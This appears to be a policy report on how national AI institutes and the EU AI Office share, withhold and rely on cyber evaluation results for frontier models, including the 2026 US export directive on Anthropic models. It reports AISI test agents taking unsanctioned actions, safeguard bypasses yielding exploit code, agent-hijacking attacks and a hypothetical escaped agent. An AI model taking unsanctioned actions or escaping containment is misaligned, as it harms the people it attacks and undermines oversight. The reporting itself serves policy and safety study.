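No public evidence links a cyberattack to anything UK AISI has published. The closest candidate is an AI-assisted attack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026. Engadget mentioned the attack alongside the Zero Energy results but did not suggest that one had led to the other. The December report can't have caused the attack, which came before it. When the report appeared, the government had not said who was responsible for the attack.

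The absence of evidence doesn't show that publication is harmless. An attacker who got an idea from a published score would have no reason to say so, and investigators usually look for how an intruder got in rather than what the intruder had read. There is no known systematic study of the question. Developers could start by checking whether attempts at particular kinds of misuse become more common after a report about them, although news coverage of a new model could cause the same increase.

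Publishing UK AISI's work on safeguards is more likely to cause harm than publishing cyber results such as scores or a doubling time. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of the best-defended systems.

Running the tests has itself created a danger, as UK AISI's test agents showed in July 2026 when they took unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that, to the best of the institute's knowledge, no real-world harm resulted. The institute ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

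The benefits of publication are also largely unmeasured. Ministers and the NCSC have used the results to urge companies to improve their security, but there is no published estimate of how many did so as a result. Haigh said his advice in December was more urgent than before but not new.

### The EU's AI Office

Unlike UK AISI, which has to ask developers to cooperate, the AI Office can require it. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined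 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so the lack of published scores may only mean that the work has just begun.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American executive order. A developer can read when the AI Office may test its model and can challenge a demand that goes further. But RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The Office could use a weakness in a company's model as evidence for a fine, whereas UK AISI would help the company fix it.

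Member states have only a limited right to the results. The Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each state is represented, before it evaluates a model, so governments should learn that a test is planned. The Act does not entitle them to the scores or transcripts. Under Article 75, as adopted in 2024, a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system can ask the Office for information about the model inside it. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the rules. A hospital regulator might get a finding this way, but a national cyber agency that only wanted to know how well a model attacks networks probably would not.

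The public is entitled to even less. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include test results. Anyone in the EU can request Commission documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect public security, commercial interests or an investigation. The AI Act's confidentiality rules allow a summary that omits protected details, so the AI Office could publish an overall judgement.

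### Germany and France

The new German institute builds on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. Its work will cover model evaluation and operational cybersecurity, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Staff who defend networks could therefore use an evaluation result without waiting for another agency to share it.

France's INESIA brings the national cybersecurity authority together with bodies for AI and metrology, the science of measurement. Its February 2026 roadmap lists offensive cybersecurity among the systemic risks it will study and commits the institute to developing ways to evaluate and certify the security of AI systems. Neither institute is known to have published a cyber score for a named model or a rule for sharing one.

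### How the bodies compare

"Not documented" in the table means that there is no known public record, which is different from a decision to withhold.

| Body | Legal basis | What is public | Who else receives results | What is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Scores for named models, test conditions, costs and known faults in the tests | Ministers, the NCSC, developers, and CAISI in joint tests | Some internal results, and most task contents and transcripts |
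| EU AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Its powers, but no known cyber score | National authorities on request in some cases, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Trade secrets, security-sensitive material and other confidential information |
| German institute | National Security Council decision, June 2026 | Its general remit | Not documented | Not documented |
| France's INESIA | Government initiative, January 2025 | Its roadmap | Not documented | Not documented |
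| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Earlier reports and, since June 2026, a joint assessment of a Chinese model | Other US agencies, and UK AISI in joint tests | Reportedly, new assessments while agencies carried out the June order |
| US classified process | Executive Order 14409, with voluntary participation | The text of the order | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The benchmark, the threshold and the framework for testing |

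## How far do pairs of governments share results, from allies to rivals?

Most of the strongest models that UK AISI tests are American, so what Britain can learn depends partly on the United States. The two countries have tested models together since 2024. But in 2026 the US government twice restricted British access to new American models, once by a formal order and once, according to press reports, by a private request to developers.

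### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

The United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety in April 2024. Their institutes agreed to work towards a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model, exchange staff, and share information about models' abilities and risks. The memorandum was a statement of intent, so it gave neither side an enforceable right to the other's results.

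By the end of that year the institutes had gone further and tested two models together before release. Their report on the second, OpenAI's o1, includes cyber tests from both institutes. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. An older model therefore beat o1 in the British test but not in the American one, so a government with only one of the two results could have misjudged how the models ranked.

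In January 2025, NIST described a joint exercise in which British and American testers looked for new ways to hijack an AI agent. Their best new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. That September, the two governments signed a technology memorandum that promised closer work between their AI institutes, including staff exchanges. The United States reportedly suspended the memorandum in December 2025 because of trade disputes.

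The institutes did much of their other work in 2025 in parallel, because each had its own agreement with each developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of its safeguards before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to CyberScoop, American testers working with OpenAI found two flaws that helped them take over another user's AI agent in half of their attempts, while British testers concentrated on biological misuse. Under separate agreements like these, each institute reports its findings to the developer, and the other institute doesn't automatically learn of them.

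The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 came after Executive Order 14409, so the new classified process did not end joint testing. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the assessment is weak evidence about whether joint tests of American models continued.

Intelligence agencies are another possible channel. The NSA and GCHQ have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s, and now also share it with Australia, Canada and New Zealand as part of the Five Eyes. Agencies from all five countries have published joint advice on AI, such as *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), but that advice is about how organisations can protect the AI systems they run and doesn't involve sharing evaluation results. The NSA runs the classified US benchmark and GCHQ's cyber centre works with UK AISI, so a result could in principle reach Britain without passing through CAISI. The agencies would keep such an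 exchange secret, so outsiders couldn't infer from a lack of announcements whether it had happened. Under originator control, UK AISI probably couldn't publish what it received.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for helping selected organisations find and fix flaws in their software.

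Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the order came in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

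The order rested on a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained at first that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reviewed Amazon's report and, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), claimed that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anybody with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Allied governments had lost access because of a result that the United States hadn't published, which made it hard for them to judge whether the danger was real.

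UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order, as Anthropic described it, had no exception for foreign evaluators, so it would have covered the institute's staff just like ordinary customers. The British government asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The same article says some export specialists doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order, since customers use the models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

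On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The commerce secretary wrote that a licence was "no longer required", even for "deemed exports", which are releases to foreign nationals inside the United States (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The Commerce Department reserved the right to reinstate the requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

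By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Its view reached the public only through Anthropic, which said CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to future models, staff to help with their tests, and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards. It made no equivalent promise to foreign institutes, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

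The shutdown probably ended sooner because it also hit American customers, but a future shutdown might spare them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off only foreigners, and few people in the United States would then have a reason to object.

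Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### Who else could use Mythos?

Other governments sought access to Anthropic's most capable models throughout this period. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost it within days because of the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals on AI governance* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

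The leaders of the G7 countries met in France days after the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the others that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models (Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*). There was also talk of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. RUSI reported that the European leaders' meeting with Trump and AI executives did not address the order and reached no firm conclusion. Chatham House warned that giving only some countries access would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between them and the rest.

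In September UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations had received it (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). UK AISI confirmed part of this in a letter, saying Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

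| Date in 2026 | What happened | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | UK AISI tests it and publishes scores |
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access to Mythos | The EU loses the offer within days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government issues its export directive | None |
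| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected organisations | None, since all of them are American |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5 for the public, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No foreign organisation has Mythos 5.1, according to UK AISI |
| September | ENISA begins testing Mythos 5 | ENISA has Mythos 5 but not 5.1 |

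Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision, but reports later that month suggested that the US government was behind it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that UK AISI would not get the two companies' new models. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told both companies to hold the models back until US authorities had judged them secure. This would fit Executive Order 14409, under which US agencies can examine a model before other trusted partners do. But the order is voluntary and doesn't forbid an ally from testing a model at the same time, so the hold went further than the order does.

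On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* said this reversed a policy that had required White House approval first. News outlets disagreed about how much had changed. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* described the end of a ban, while Stan's (2026) *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* described continued access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, which helps explain the disagreement.

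Narayan named one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is weak evidence that the hold had ended, since the reports of a hold had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence in OpenAI's case, but it came out after the model's release, so it doesn't show when the testers first got access. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

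Analysts disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought the loss of Mythos 5.1 was only the beginning. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes that depend on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, the United States also loses by excluding the British testers, because they may find weaknesses that its own smaller team misses.

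Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, made a similar argument about defence. American bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so an ally that can't find the flaws in its own power grid is a problem for the US military too. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were only three to eight months behind the American ones, which limits how long allies can wait. But the administration had reasons for caution. According to Ferren, it reportedly acted after learning that unauthorised people had used restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones.

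### When can a result replace access to the model?

A government can receive evaluation results without the model, or the model without any results. Which one it needs depends on what it wants to do.

A result is enough for some decisions. A finance ministry deciding whether to tell banks to install security updates faster can act on CAISI's headline judgement without running its own test, provided it trusts CAISI and knows which version of the model CAISI tested. In September, ENISA could test Mythos 5 freely, but it could learn little that way about what had changed in 5.1.

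A government with access to the model can run its own tests instead of relying on someone else's result, if it has testers, a suitable test environment and enough time. Computing power is often the cheapest part. The median attempt on UK AISI's hardest simulated network cost a few hundred dollars, but the institute had to build the network first.

The kind of access also matters, because a public account is a poor substitute for an evaluator's version. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system sends it to the older Opus 4.8. The system tells the user, but someone who ran cyber tasks through a public account and recorded only the final score would partly be measuring Opus 4.8. RUSI therefore objected that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political designations rather than levels of technical access. A partner could have either designation without getting a version with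 reduced safeguards.

For three purposes, one can't stand in for the other:

- **Finding flaws in a country's own systems** requires the model. Two British government pilots with frontier AI identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. An American score, however detailed, would not have found any of them.
- **Learning how a model did on a secret test** requires the result. Britain could have full access to a model and still not know whether it passed the NSA's classified threshold, because it doesn't have the benchmark.
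- **Improving safeguards before launch** requires early access to the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that a later review can still uncover problems, but by then the developer has already released the model.

Early access to a model isn't always worth pursuing. RUSI warned against treating it as a mark of exclusivity, because tests before release are limited and a benchmark score doesn't show how useful a model would be in a real operation. For general advice to companies about patching, a test in the week after release may be almost as good as one before it.

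A University of Surrey paper recommended that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. The events of June 2026 support this advice, since a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden an order from the company's own government. A guarantee from Washington would probably contain an exception for national security, the reason the United States gave in June. But it could still require the United States, if it suspended an ally's access to a model, to give that ally its headline judgement and say whether the danger affected systems the ally was already running.

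### How nuclear sharing stopped and resumed

Close allies have stopped sharing sensitive research before. Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research during the Second World War under a secret 1943 agreement, and British scientists helped build the first bombs. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ended nearly all of this sharing. Congress had not seen the wartime agreement when it passed the Act, so the agreement gave Britain little protection.

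Talks about restoring cooperation with the United States stalled in 1950, when the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Sharing resumed after 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs. Sputnik increased American interest in combining the allies' scientific work. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

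The 1946 law slowed Britain down and made it repeat work the Americans had already done, but did not stop it from getting the bomb. The two countries resumed sharing in 1958, partly because of a shared fear and partly because Britain now had something to offer. In AI, Britain has testers to offer but no frontier model of its own, so it has less bargaining power than it had then. Delays also matter more in AI, because a score on a cyber evaluation may be out of date after a few months. Weapon designs stay useful for decades, so the partners could still benefit from sharing them after a twelve-year gap.

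### What could rivals share?

Rivals have more reason to withhold results from each other, but they also have risks in common. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical AI safety in 2025 to see how risky it would be for a state to cooperate on them with a geopolitical rival, taking the United States and China as their main case. They asked whether cooperation could do any of four things:

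1. advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
2. help the rival catch up or get ahead
3. expose sensitive information about other strategic technology
4. give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into shared software

Evaluation methods do fairly well on the first question because a test measures a model without improving it, though a hard test may lead to improvements indirectly if developers treat it as a target. On the second question, the danger comes from elicitation techniques and from tests precise enough to guide a developer towards a harmful ability. Methods for testing harmless abilities may not have this problem.

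Cyber evaluation causes the most trouble on the third question, because a realistic test can expose a state's own hacking methods and weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues contrasted this with tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, which rivals could develop together without revealing such knowledge. The answer to the fourth question depends on the form of cooperation. Writing test questions together carries little risk, but a joint test may require each side to give the other access to its evaluation systems and models.

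They concluded that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, or on methods for verifying claims about AI systems. They did not rule out all cooperation on evaluations. Software for running tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect, seemed much less sensitive than the tests themselves, because it can be shared without any secret tasks.

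The study has two limits as a guide to sharing results. It covers joint research, not cases where a state only hands over a finding. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation to later work. Those benefits matter because a risky exchange may still be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster, while some safe exchanges may be pointless. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that at least some cyber findings can reach a rival without much harm. The institutes published it, so Chinese officials could read it, and it concerned a model that the Chinese already had.

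In the early 1960s, the United States deliberately gave the Soviet Union, its main Cold War rival, the basic idea of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The closest equivalent in AI would be a method for containing agents during a test. Sharing one would make a rival's laboratory less likely to attack somebody by accident, and wouldn't require either side to reveal a score or an attack.

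Even cooperation on safety can be politically fragile. From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on protecting and monitoring nuclear material. The programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing US weapon secrets.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement required them to exchange test results.

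In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its own statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The difference may be only in wording, but governments that haven't agreed on a name for the subject may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

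A channel for reporting incidents requires much less trust than sharing evaluation results. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, the United States could send China the agent's network addresses and advice on blocking it, without disclosing the model's score or how the testers brought out its abilities. China could do the same if one of its agents attacked an American company.

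A warning about an unpatched flaw would be harder to share. The United States would have to judge whether China might exploit the flaw before everyone had installed a fix. Under China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities, the Chinese government, rather than the laboratory that found the flaw, would have to warn the United States, and the government might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

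## How does secrecy limit the international network of AI institutes?

AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have worked together through the International Network since November 2024. They have jointly written guidance and run three testing exercises, but none produced a public cyber score for a leading closed model. Government secrecy may be the reason, but so may the members' differences in staff, access to models and legal duties.

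### What the members agreed to share

The idea for the network dates from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Hemmadi (2024), in *AI safety institutes form network*, reported that eleven governments had agreed that their new agencies would share information and research on AI systems. But the text they signed, the Seoul Statement of Intent, only listed steps that governments "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". Each government decides what is appropriate, so it can withhold a cyber finding without breaking the agreement. The words "as appropriate" also limit sharing under the Council of Europe's AI convention and the US executive order of June 2026.

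The Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), their mission statement describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members "aim to facilitate" a common technical understanding of risks and chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. The US government also hoped that the Network would "minimize duplication of resources". None of these passages commits a member to share its evaluation results.

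At the same event, the United States announced the TRAINS Taskforce to test models for national security risks, including cyber risks. Its experts came from US departments and agencies, among them the NSA. The US institute led the taskforce and chaired the Network, so the same officials would have known what they were leaving out of the international discussions. This suggests that the United States never intended to share sensitive findings through the Network.

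The Network then shifted its focus further towards methods. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the British government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. In February 2026 the members published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations in both UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

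The institutes' latest known meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the main product, the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and says that the members will turn to agents next. The guide covers existing automated tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, agentic evaluations and studies of human uplift. A government that wants to judge cyber risk would need most of these, including agentic evaluations such as UK AISI's 32-step range and uplift studies such as RAND's trial with 157 people.

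### Three joint exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each member did in the joint exercises. Its search in October 2026 found no published exercise later than July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability | The three leads: the US, the UK and Singapore | Small differences in method can change results |
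| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in the language part | Safety prompts in ten languages, and cyber benchmarks | Singapore, with further tests by Japan and Australia; the UK for cyber | Automated grading is much less reliable in some languages than in others |
| July 2025 | Six unnamed models, two of them used only as graders | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cyber challenges | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia for cyber | Automated graders often disagree with people, and faults in a test can look like weaknesses in a model |

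The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leads of the February 2025 exercise, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model graded the answers and people checked the grades. According to Adan and colleagues, the human checkers disagreed with the model's grades more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

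The cyber part of the February exercise included an internal French benchmark, so at least one member has been willing to contribute one of its own cyber tests. Adan and colleagues don't say which other members could see its contents.

The July exercise was the largest the Network had run. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's cyber part in detail. The tasks came from two public benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and Intercode, with 79 tasks. The testers ran two openly available models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with standard programming tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect.

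Most settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most, with Cybench much harder than Intercode for both models. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, while Model F often gave up early.

The members chose this design to learn how to test agents, and the report says that the models' capabilities weren't the main focus. It therefore left most of the questions about dangerous cyber ability untested:

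- **The strongest models.** Both models in the cyber part were open, and the report warns that the results may not hold for larger, closed ones.
- **Long attacks.** The tasks were separate challenges rather than a chain across a network. UK AISI has since allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its 32-step range, 40 times the standard limit in July.
- **Unseen tasks.** Models may have met public benchmark tasks in their training data.
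- **Real targets.** Nobody tested defended networks, flaws in software that people use, or ways around a developer's safeguards.

The cyber part used public benchmarks and open models, so the members had little to hide from each other. That makes it useful for working out which of the Network's problems would remain without secrecy.

### Repeated tests

Suppose institute A tests a model and keeps the result secret. Institute B has access to the same model but doesn't know which tests A ran or where the model failed, so it has to choose or build its own tasks, find prompts that work and check the grading. If A shares only the score and B trusts A, B can skip the test, but it has to repeat most of the work to find out what the score means.

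This repetition mainly uses up staff time, because experts need far longer to build a test network than to run a model on it.

Some institutes test the same systems in parallel, as the British and American institutes did with Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. But there is no public evidence that secrecy caused the overlap, since their separate agreements with the company would have led to separate tests anyway. Duplication is also limited to the few institutes that have early access to models.

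Some repetition is useful because two tests can give different results, as the British and American tests of OpenAI's o1 did. Repeating a test without comparing the results is wasteful, and secrecy makes that more likely.

### Unequal knowledge

Thurnherr pointed out that the British and American institutes hold a special position in the Network because both countries are home to frontier AI companies. A developer typically gives early access to a few institutes, which report to the developer and to their own governments. The other members learn only what others choose to publish, often after the model is on sale, and Network membership doesn't entitle them to more.

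Even a favoured institute can be left out. In September 2026, UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. The EU has legal powers over developers that the other members lack, but according to the Paris Peace Forum, the European Commission acknowledged in July 2026 that most independent evaluation of advanced models takes place outside the EU. The Commission also said that European organisations could see little of how developers grant access. It announced an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity, and planned for cases where access to a model is restricted or withdrawn.

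The joint exercises were also unequal in who ran the models. In all three, the institutes that led the work did so. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading method. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise. Kenya, the Network's only African member, has fewer resources than most members, but Canada is rich. The published reports don't show whether either country wanted to run models but couldn't, or had agreed to specialise in other work.

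In July, the automated graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the Network. Kenya checked the Kiswahili results and was best placed to notice bad grades in them, but it had no control over the graders. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors.

Unequal knowledge is the best-documented effect that people attribute to secrecy. Secrecy's contribution is less clear, because a country without early access to a model would know less even if no government classified anything.

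### A hospital, a power grid and one score

Suppose a small state has no AI institute and can fund protection for only its hospitals or its power grid this year. In April 2026, an ally tells it only that the strongest new model completed an attack on a simulated office network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed one on a simulated industrial network. Officials conclude that the grid is safe for now and spend the money on the hospitals.

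Those were UK AISI's real results for Claude Mythos Preview, but the institute also reported that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the industrial range. A month later, a newer version completed that range. Officials who knew why the first version had failed would have been less confident about the grid. They might have spent some of the money on separating the grid's office computers from its control systems.

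The headline score is still a good reason to install security updates faster, but it doesn't tell officials how to divide a limited budget.

More detail would help the state only if it had people who could read a task-level result and compare the simulated network with its own. The state would also need to know what equipment its hospitals and power stations use, which no foreign institute can tell it.

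### Relying on another country's result

It would save work if one government could accept another's test as good enough for its own decisions. The International Network has no known agreement to do so. Before relying on a result from institute A, institute B would need to know at least four things:

1. which version of the model A tested, and with which safeguards
2. what instructions, tools and token limit the model had
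3. how A graded the attempts, and whether people checked the grades
4. whether failures came from the model or from faults in the test

The July exercise shows why the last two matter. In the fraud and data-leak tasks, one automated grader's judgments differed from human judgments in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. In the cyber part, a keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One Intercode task gave the wrong filename, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues thought that better models would have worked around such faults, but that the scores might still be too low.

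Canada's analysts found that when an ordinary user gave an agent a harmless task, both models behaved more safely in Farsi than in English, even if an attacker had hidden instructions in the material. When the analysts looked more closely, they saw that the agents were often failing to use their tools, so anyone who saw only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The analysts expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

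In its guidance, the Network tells evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way but lets them change prompts and settings to bring out each model's best performance. Two careful institutes can therefore follow the guidance and get different scores.

Canada's institute has gone further in saying what evaluators should report. Its advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks them to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and the uncertainty. It also recommends "selective disclosure", or withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. UK AISI's summary of the advice gives cyber datasets and jailbreak insights as examples. Withholding such details is sensible in a public report, but a second institute needs the cyber dataset to check the result.

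The faults and grading errors are documented, but the claim that secrecy prevents governments from relying on each other's results is an inference. No member is known to have rejected a partner's finding because details were missing.

### Agreeing on a danger threshold

Governments that wanted a common threshold for dangerous cyber ability would have to choose a test, agree on the score that counts as dangerous and see which models reach it. According to Hemmadi, sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds at which potential harms would become "intolerable". That left each company to define its own. The United States has since set a government threshold but classified it.

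A secret threshold could obstruct an agreement. In a hypothetical case, Japan proposes to its partners that a model is dangerous if it scores at least 50% on a public cyber test. American officials think 50% is too high because they know of a model that scores only 40% but exceeds their classified threshold. Explaining this would help outsiders work out the secret threshold, so the officials can either agree to a number they believe is wrong or object without giving a reason. If they object, Japan can't tell whether the objection is based on evidence or commercial interest.

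The Network had begun to work on this problem. In 2024 its members agreed that assessments of AI risk should be transparent and reproducible. A benchmark that one member classifies is neither transparent to the others nor reproducible by them. "Interpreting tests" was also one of the Network's original priorities, yet the 2026 guide excludes the interpretation of results.

This effect is the most speculative, since there is no public record of members negotiating over a cyber threshold and failing because of secret evidence. Members might still disagree after reading the same transcripts, because a country with old hospital computers could reasonably want a lower threshold than one that has just replaced its own.

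### What scientific panels can use

Most governments aren't in the Network and depend on summaries of the evidence. One is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In it, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review research. Another will come from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The 40-member panel is to assess existing research on non-military AI.

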